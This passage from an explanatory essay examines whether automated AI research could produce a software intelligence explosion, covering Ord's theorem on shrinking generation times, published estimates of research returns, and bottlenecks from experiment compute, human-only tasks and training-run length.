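Ord suggests that $A\log(A)$ could arise in practice if $A$ counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", preferred this form for much the same reason. Ord concedes that the range of equations between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate each other's work or ideas get harder to find. He says that without a further argument, this range would merit only a footnote.

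### Rounds of improvement and Ord's theorem

The further argument concerns time. In a continuous equation, every tiny improvement goes back to work instantly. Real improvements arrive in rounds: a company trains a model, the model does research, and the results go into the next model. If each round takes one unit of time, the continuous equation becomes

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If $f(A) = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1, Moravec's continuous version reaches infinity at time 1. When growth happens in rounds, $A$ has only reached 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million, which is far faster than exponential growth, but it can't become infinite by any date because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then, and each adds a finite amount.

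A singularity is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. The length of a round is the generation time, and Ord proves that $A$ becomes infinite on a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- All the generation times, added together without end, come to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, since it lets infinitely many steps fit into a limited time.
- $A$ eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue.

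Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the generation time falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., while each round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. $A$ grows extremely fast, but the generation times have no finite total, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the $n$th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$, which shrinks very slightly faster, and adds only $1/n$ to $A$. After a million rounds $A$ has risen by only about 14, but it still reaches infinity after about 100 times the length of the first round.

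Solomonoff's 1985 scenario shows how generation time could shrink. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because speed doubles without limit and the generation times sum to four years.

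In Solomonoff's own, more careful model, the cost of computing halves every four years and the yearly budget for AI researchers is fixed. The "infinity point" comes after about 11 years if a year's budget buys a tenth of the computer science community's capacity at the initial price, and after about 21 years if it buys a hundredth. Solomonoff also warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are failing.

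If there is a minimum time per doubling, the series of two years, one year and half a year no longer leads to infinite speed after four years. Suppose no generation of computers can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but after that speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start.

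A minimum time between upgrades can slow growth long before the date when efficiency supposedly becomes infinite. Suppose that in Chan and colleagues' example the automated researchers get an upgrade only every three months, roughly the time a long training run takes. With everything else the same, a gain in efficiency of about 370-fold takes about 27 months instead of 17, and efficiency no longer becomes infinite at month 19. Growth still accelerates, and efficiency rises more than 800-fold over the following nine months.

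The example also shows why a falling doubling time is poor evidence of a coming singularity. Doublings can take a week on average because one three-month round contains a dozen doublings. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, makes the related point that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a finished model, take only seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

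### Very fast growth without a singularity

Ord's theorem still allows growth to be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, as long as each round brings a larger percentage gain than the one before. Ord regards this as the default. If an AI measure grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, there would never be a singularity, but after two years the measure would be about 80 million times its starting value.

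Hardly anyone believes growth would actually become infinite, and Ord isn't sure that any researcher in the field does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that limits will slow growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola can still be the best description of the steep part, just as an exponential describes the early spread of a disease. Chan and colleagues' calculation requires $r$ to stay near 1.39 and the rounds to be short, but only for nine doublings.

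The theorem changes what the acceleration probably looks like. Ord sketches a path that begins with exponential growth at the speed of human researchers. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed, then levels off as improvements run out. Most of the acceleration on this path comes from the handover to AI, whereas in the power-law model growth keeps accelerating after the handover is complete.

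The pace would not be manageable in either case. Even if automation made AI progress ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier rate.

Other changes to the equation could slow the growth it predicts. In Jones's version, if $\lambda$ is high enough, a million researchers working for one month can make as much progress as far fewer researchers working on one long project. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel, so $r$ alone no longer determines the outcome. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would involve.

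Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on what $A$ measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player. Both descriptions are correct, since Elo is a logarithm of the odds. It is harder to create a singularity by switching scales this way, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But a measure like METR's time horizon can create one. A model that never failed on that kind of task would have an infinite horizon, even though it might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea.

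Ord concludes that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on $f(A)$ over its whole range, but researchers can measure only the part that AI has already covered. An estimate of $r$ above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for continued acceleration. Ord would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

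## Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ or $\beta$ directly. Researchers usually estimate their ratio, $r$, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Both growth rates have to be logarithmic, because $r$ counts doublings. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. They base the effort figure on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. That gives $r$ = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, so fully automated research would neither speed up nor slow down.

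Now suppose efficiency grows tenfold a year with the same growth in effort. Then $r$ is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 (dividing 10 by 3 would wrongly give 3.3), so each doubling of effort produces slightly more than two doublings of efficiency. With $\lambda$ at 1, each doubling of efficiency after full automation would take about 70% as long as the one before. Researchers have published both growth figures, and the choice between them can determine whether the model predicts steady progress or an explosion.

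### Why growth has to be steady

In Jones's equation, rising effort pushes the growth rate of efficiency up, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas pushes it down. The simple ratio equals $r$ when these two effects cancel, so that efficiency grows at a constant rate. Otherwise the ratio can be badly wrong. If a company freezes its research budget and efficiency still improves by 20% that year, effort growth is zero and the ratio is infinite, whatever the true $r$.

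Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give a real example from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew 23%, a ratio of about 2.4. But when they fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements, they estimated $r$ at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Their fitted exponents imply that, at those rates, efficiency growth would be far from steady, with the growth rate shrinking by about 17% a year.

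For AI, the ratio is a fair approximation up to about 2024, because efficiency had grown smoothly for a decade. It is less reliable for 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has jumped and the resulting efficiency gains have not yet appeared, a ratio calculated now would understate $r$.

### The published estimates

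Besides chess, Erdil and his coauthors studied four fields where they had only one long-run growth figure for efficiency. They measured effort by counting the distinct authors who published on each topic. They combined these data with a deliberately vague starting assumption that gave $r$ a 90% range of 0.03 to 37.5. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates in 2025, also by counting authors.

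| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | – | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | – |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | – |
| Chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | – |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, where *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculated a 95% interval from the standard error. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues give a range of 0.38 to 2.71 for the subfield missing from the table.

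Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The language-model estimate matters most for AI research, and its lower end is only just above 1. The high estimate for logic solvers deserves little weight because its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

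In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected doubling times for efficiency across AI and estimated that $r$ is between 1 and 4. The doubling times range from 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota to 16 months for training image-recognition systems. For language models, they started from about 8 months for training and under 4 months for the cost of running a model, and settled on roughly 6 months for both. They also cite a survey of algorithms in general, in which nearly half the types had barely improved on large problems over several decades. Estimates of $r$ tend to come from fields that have made measurable progress, so they may be too optimistic about any new approach to AI.

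These estimates are also less independent than they look, because Ho worked on both sets in the table and later models reuse the numbers. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25 from the 2024 survey, and Chan and colleagues base their tenfold speedup on Ho and Whitfill's averages.

### Three, three and a half, or ten times a year

The disagreement about efficiency growth is large enough to move $r$ across the threshold. If research effort triples each year, the rival figures give:

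| Yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models. It leaves out later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. One estimate puts the switch to reasoning models alone at the equivalent of ten times more pretraining compute. (Such models also cost much more to run, which matters if they are to serve as researchers.)

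Both figures are for the whole process, so differences in coverage can't explain the gap between 3.5 and 10. The period probably matters, because a one-time tenfold gain adds 26% a year if spread over ten years but more than triples efficiency each year if spread over two. Poor data on compute is another likely cause. Researchers calculate efficiency as the improvement left over after accounting for training compute, so if they underestimate a model's compute, they overestimate the gain from its algorithms. Compute estimates have been uncertain for models released since 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Ho's tenfold figure dates from February 2026. The 3.5 figure is also imprecise, with a 95% range of about 2 to 37 times a year.

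The cost of running models provides a partial check on the pretraining figure. After researchers removed the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the compute open models needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. This is close to the pretraining figure, but it comes from a small set of models over less than two years. For now, 3-fold a year is better supported than 10-fold, though it probably misses some recent progress.

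### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a correct growth figure might not apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Ho's 2024 study implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from.

They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed its newer components one at a time. Most of these components had each improved efficiency less than twofold. Together with the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, the changes they tested improved efficiency 7.9-fold at small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement.

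They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's lead widened as compute increased. They extrapolated that lead to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, on a slightly different comparison, 352-fold at 2023 levels. Dividing compute better between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 level. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

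Some of that growth required no further discoveries. After researchers invented the Transformer, its advantage kept increasing because companies bought more chips. Crediting the whole increase to research effort gives an estimate of $r$ that is too high for a world where the number of chips stays fixed.

It is hard to say how much too high the estimate of $r$ is. The changes that helped equally at every scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in 11 years. Dividing that growth rate by the growth rate of effort, which tripled every year, gives an $r$ of about 0.08. This is far too pessimistic, because a leading company already has enough chips to work at large scale. If its automated researchers invented something as good as the Transformer, the company would immediately get the full benefit for its scale. It would miss only the extra benefit from buying more chips, and any ideas that nobody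 tests at full size because they look useless in small trials.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether efficiency appears to grow at all. Gundlach and his coauthors consider a series of increasingly large models that all use a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so their growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

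Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about research that leading companies have had little reason to do. The 88% figure is also uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the analysis stops in 2023. There is good evidence that scale biases $r$ upward, but nobody knows by how much.

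### Progress in data

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Companies have become better at filtering text from the internet, and they pay for expert examples and practice tasks for later training. If Millidge is right, some past gains won't recur, because a company can remove the junk from its training text only once.

The estimates also leave data out of the inputs in the denominator. Suppose a company spends a fifth of its research budget on data, and its use of data grows fivefold a year while its other inputs triple. Total effort then grows about 3.3-fold a year instead of threefold. If efficiency triples each year, counting data lowers $r$ from 1 to about 0.91, enough to turn steady progress into a slowdown.

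For pretraining up to 2023, "most" looks too strong. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the makers of a new dataset reported a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web datasets were within threefold of one another. Measured in doublings, even a tenfold gain is less than a quarter of a 22,000-fold improvement. But these comparisons don't cover the data for later training, which companies now spend heavily on.

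The best reply to Millidge is that AI can produce much of this newer data, as it already does for mathematics and coding, and could help design the practice tasks. Progress in data would then be part of the feedback loop. This approach works less well where checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's judgement.

### Research effort is hard to count

The simplest measure of effort is the number of people doing research, but it isn't obvious which people to count. With efficiency tripling each year, three measures that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports would give very different results:

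- OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, which gives an $r$ of 1.3.
- A combination of staff and experiment compute, weighted by spending, grew about 3.2-fold, which gives 0.96.
- Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew about 23% a year, which gives more than 5.

The last figure compares progress at the frontier with the growth of a much broader workforce. The first figure attributes all the progress to OpenAI's staff, although they also had far more compute for experiments. Counting researchers who publish papers is also flawed, because leading companies keep much of their work secret and ideas come from neighbouring fields.

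A count of researchers can be far too low and still give the right $r$, because only its growth rate enters the calculation. If the people who publish papers are always a tenth of the true workforce, the error cancels. The error matters when that proportion changes, as it might in a young field where a small group of specialists grows much faster than the wider group whose work they use. Chan and colleagues conclude that the error could go in either direction. Poor data on research effort is therefore a reason to widen the range for $r$, but doesn't by itself favour a slow or a fast takeoff.

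### Falling research productivity in other industries

Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of other industries by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development had all needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

For the US economy as a whole, productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew 5.15%. The ratio of these growth rates is 0.27, and the economists' own method gives 0.32. If returns to AI software research were that low, with $\lambda$ at 1, each doubling of efficiency after full automation would take more than four times as long as the last, so an intelligence explosion would end almost as soon as it started.

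But ideas can get harder to find while $r$ stays above 1. In the chip industry, $r$ was about 5 even though the research needed for each doubling rose steeply, because the number of transistors had grown far more than the research effort. In computer vision, Erdil and his coauthors put $\beta$ at about 1, so ideas get harder to find there too. Their $r$ is still 1.44 because they estimate that extra research effort speeds up progress substantially, though the data allow only very imprecise estimates of the two exponents separately.

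The evidence for the economy-wide figure of 0.32 is also fairly weak. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data, they got an $r$ of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity had risen together so closely that 67 years of data contained about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Bloom and his coauthors had also measured effort indirectly, by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. These problems don't overturn the broad lesson that progress tends to need more and more research, but the figure doesn't deserve much weight as a forecast for AI software, for which there are direct, if poor, estimates.

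### What AI companies could publish

AI companies hold much of the data that would narrow the range. The growth rate of efficiency should come first: in the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability*, it accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion would happen, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues propose a longer list, which includes:

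- The training compute of each model since 2024, so that outsiders can separate better algorithms from bigger computers.
- Efficiency gains at several scales of compute, to show how much progress would remain if chips stopped growing.
- Yearly research spending on staff, experiment compute and inference compute, with the growth of each, along with spending on data.
- The number of researchers and engineers, separately and by seniority.

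Total spending would be less useful without price data, because the amount of research a dollar buys changes as computing gets cheaper each year and salaries don't.

Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would be rough, but they would help separate the effects of staff and compute, which can't be done with the historical data because the two have grown together.

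## Checking for bottlenecks in experiments, human tasks and training time

If $r$ is above 1, progress speeds up as long as research effort grows in step with the automated workforce. Research effort might not keep pace, because researchers need chips to run experiments, AI may be unable to do some of the work, and a new model takes months to train. Any of these could slow progress even if $r$ is well above 1.

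### The elasticity of substitution

How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, a bakery might spend half its money on bakers and half on ovens, then hire 100 times as many bakers without buying more ovens.

| Elasticity of substitution | Bread with 100 times the bakers | Most bread with unlimited bakers |
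|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

At 0, the extra bakers are useless without ovens. Below 1 there is a ceiling on output, and at 1 or above there isn't. The table comes from a standard formula:

$$Y = \left[sK^{\rho} + (1-s)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $K$, $L$ and $Y$ are ovens, bakers and bread as multiples of today's amounts, $s$ is the share of costs spent on ovens, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so the term for bakers shrinks towards zero as their number grows. If the number of ovens stays the same, bread can't rise above $s^{1/\rho}$ times today's amount.

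Economists often estimate $\sigma$ from how firms respond to prices. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of ovens, and bakeries respond by using 2% more ovens per baker, the elasticity is 2.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, a shortage of compute for experiments could limit how much automated researchers achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to such an explosion. Studies of American manufacturing estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about 6 times as fast as today. Estimates from across the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

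Those ceilings assume that compute and labour each account for half of research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates compute's share at about two thirds. With that share, the ceiling of 6 falls to less than 3.

Manufacturing may be a poor guide, so Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

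Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, high enough for extra researchers to make up for a fixed stock of chips. For the second, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless unless the company can also run more large experiments.

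The two estimates differ because compute got cheaper while training runs got much bigger. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls by 90%, and the largest runs grow 100-fold. An experiment of near-frontier size then costs ten times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If we measure raw compute, they bought far more of it as its price fell, which suggests that it can replace labour. But the price of large experiments rose, so if we measure those instead, the higher spending suggests that the companies couldn't do without them.

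The second estimate rests on the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite almost the opposite split for the same company and year, with experiments using nine times as much compute as final training runs. (A wrong ratio would do no harm if it were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.)

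The first estimate also has a problem, because the result disappeared after the adjustment for the size of training runs. If raw compute were the right thing to count, the change should have made no difference. Model size probably matters, but these data can't show how much.

### What the elasticity does to the threshold

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, an $r$ above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

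At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but acceleration is still much harder. Extra AI labour improves only labour's share of the research, which Ho and Whitfill put at about a third. They therefore divide $r$ by three, which lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. So limited compute could prevent an explosion without stopping progress.

### Ways to get more from each chip

Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms let researchers run experiments with less compute. If efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. The number of experiments then grows along with the workforce, and the condition is again that $r$ is above 1.

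This works only if experiments on models of that ability remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas at, say, 1% of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms don't help, because they improve the test models and the frontier models equally. Forethought answers that progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about a world with a fixed stock of chips, because some past gains, such as the Transformer's growing advantage, came from the increase in scale itself.

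A lot therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, and might learn to do it better. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports less encouraging research from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

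Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that the benefit depends on how ideas relate to each other. Even a good researcher has to test every idea if the success of one doesn't help predict the success of the next, but can skip most of the tests if similar ideas tend to give similar results. In AI research, they clearly do to some extent. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

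Forethought adds that only one route has to succeed. If large experiments are too expensive, automated researchers could work on the software around a finished model or on its training data. Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, with equal shares for compute and labour, progress could reach about 30 times today's pace, so compute would limit only the later stages of an explosion. But if compute's share is two thirds, the same elasticity limits progress to less than 8 times today's pace. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

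Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now settle more than further modelling would. One experiment would give teams randomly chosen compute budgets. If teams with a tenth of the compute found improvements nearly as valuable, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Another would test whether algorithms that did well in small training runs still do well in large ones, but a test at frontier scale requires a frontier company's chips.

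### Tasks that only people can do

Even with plenty of compute for experiments, the tasks left to people could hold up research if AI can do only some of them. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this case. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. In the model, research tasks are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

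If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, and there is no limit on how much of that work it does, research output relative to humans working alone is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.61, the exponent is about −2.56. The ceiling is then $0.5^{-2.56}$, or about 6 times the human-only level, with half the tasks automated, and about 370 times with nine tenths automated. Part of the gain comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. When AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, which would double output even at an elasticity of zero. The rest comes from abundant AI work partly making up for scarce human work.

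Reaching those ceilings takes an enormous amount of AI labour. Tadepalli's formula gives these levels of research output, as multiples of the human-only level:

| AI labour compared with human labour | Half the tasks automated | Nine tenths automated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

When AI supplies only as much labour as people do, automating nine tenths of the tasks is no better than automating half, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. When half the tasks are automated, increasing AI labour from 100 to 1,000 times that amount adds almost nothing. An explosion therefore requires AI to keep taking over more tasks and to keep getting cheaper to run.

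Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, much like the $r$ of earlier models. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both have to be above 1 for progress to accelerate in the long run.

The efficiency return is estimated at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

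Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but didn't get cheaper fast enough. The simulations reflect the spread of some very noisy estimates so, as Tadepalli stresses, the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

The capability return is probably less certain than it looks. It depends on the assumptions that if AI can do one task that takes a person eight hours, it can do every task of that length, and that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research. But a short decision about which project to fund may be harder to automate than a long programming job. If such decisions make up even a few percent of research, they could remain unautomated while the time horizon keeps doubling.

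The model also leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look easier. Two other omissions make it look harder. The model can represent AI with better research taste than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and AI never automates all the tasks in it. Tadepalli says full automation would need a different model.

### How strong the human bottleneck is

Tadepalli's ceilings are very sensitive to the elasticity. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the growth equation) argues for a lower value. He cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the typical elasticity was about 0.5. At that value, Tadepalli's ceilings fall from 6 to 4 and from 370 to 100.

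In Benjamin Jones's model, machines already account for about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely good at the tasks they do now, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, research could go up to 4 times as fast, and if it took over nine tenths, up to 225 times. Even if AI were infinitely good at its tasks, it would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make research ten times as fast.

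Jones's best evidence comes from an earlier case in which machines became vastly better at one part of research. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but a computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much, because economists still have to do the other parts of the research.

AI research may have a higher elasticity than most sciences. The study of scientific fields looked at variation in the people on research teams, not in their machines. Jones also expects weaker limits in fields that are almost entirely thinking, such as software design. AI research is partly like that, but it also depends on experiments, which Jones expects to hold back fields such as drug development.

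### Agents that run out of easy improvements

Both of these models treat progress as a single quantity, so an improvement that AI finds is as good as one that a person finds. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They picture research as an apple tree with a person and a robot picking from it. The robot is fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

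$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples within the robot's reach (not the exponent in Jones's growth equation), $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on humans and AI agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how fast each finds apples.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money. On a small budget, agents alone would pick 46% of the apples and people alone 39%. On twice that budget, agents would pick 50% and people 63%. Running the agents for longer wouldn't help, because they can't reach the other half.

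Results from early 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and the roughly 20 that worked cut training time by about 11% in total. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, one human invention, the Muon optimiser, cut the time by 21% and has since been used to train much larger models. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each.

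These examples are already old, and the model implies that they should date quickly, since each new generation of AI can find harder ideas. It predicts that progress will jump after every release and then slow down. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. That depends on how many useful ideas are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody has measured.

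Cunningham and Shetty assume that AI labour is plentiful, so, unlike Tadepalli, they can't say whether a company could afford enough of it. They also leave out experiment compute. Combining the models would therefore add obstacles to each.

### The length of training runs

Adding researchers doesn't make a three-month training run finish any sooner, so having to train each new model from scratch would delay an explosion.

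Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the delay would be modest if companies shortened their runs along the way. The argument goes like this:

1. Without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles.
2. With retraining, the pace of the whole cycle doubles only if the training run also takes half as long.
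3. A company can halve the run by spending one doubling of efficiency on speed. It trains an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute.
4. So the pace now doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Cutting a training run from 96 days to 3 takes five halvings, which use up a 32-fold gain in efficiency that could have made the model more capable. The delay is also much worse if the explosion would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings.

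Forethought also built a simple simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. It measures the time until efficiency becomes infinite in the equations, which is useful only for comparing cases:

| | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles every 3 doublings of efficiency | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Pace doubles every 1.5 doublings of efficiency | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

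Retraining now makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. The simple argument put the increase at only 20% because it assumed that training runs were already short by the time AI took over the research. Forethought concludes that if training still takes about three months when full automation arrives, an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless companies find large improvements that don't require retraining.

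Companies can make such improvements by training a finished model further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Forethought cites an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often improved performance on particular tasks as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. It is unclear how many of these gains can be added to one base model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress.

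Shorter runs also have a physical limit, because a company can halve the time only if it can split the training across its chips efficiently enough. Training data can cause delays too. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought expects progress to slow, though not stop, once AI has to produce training data better than anything humans could supply.

### Signs of a bottleneck inside a company

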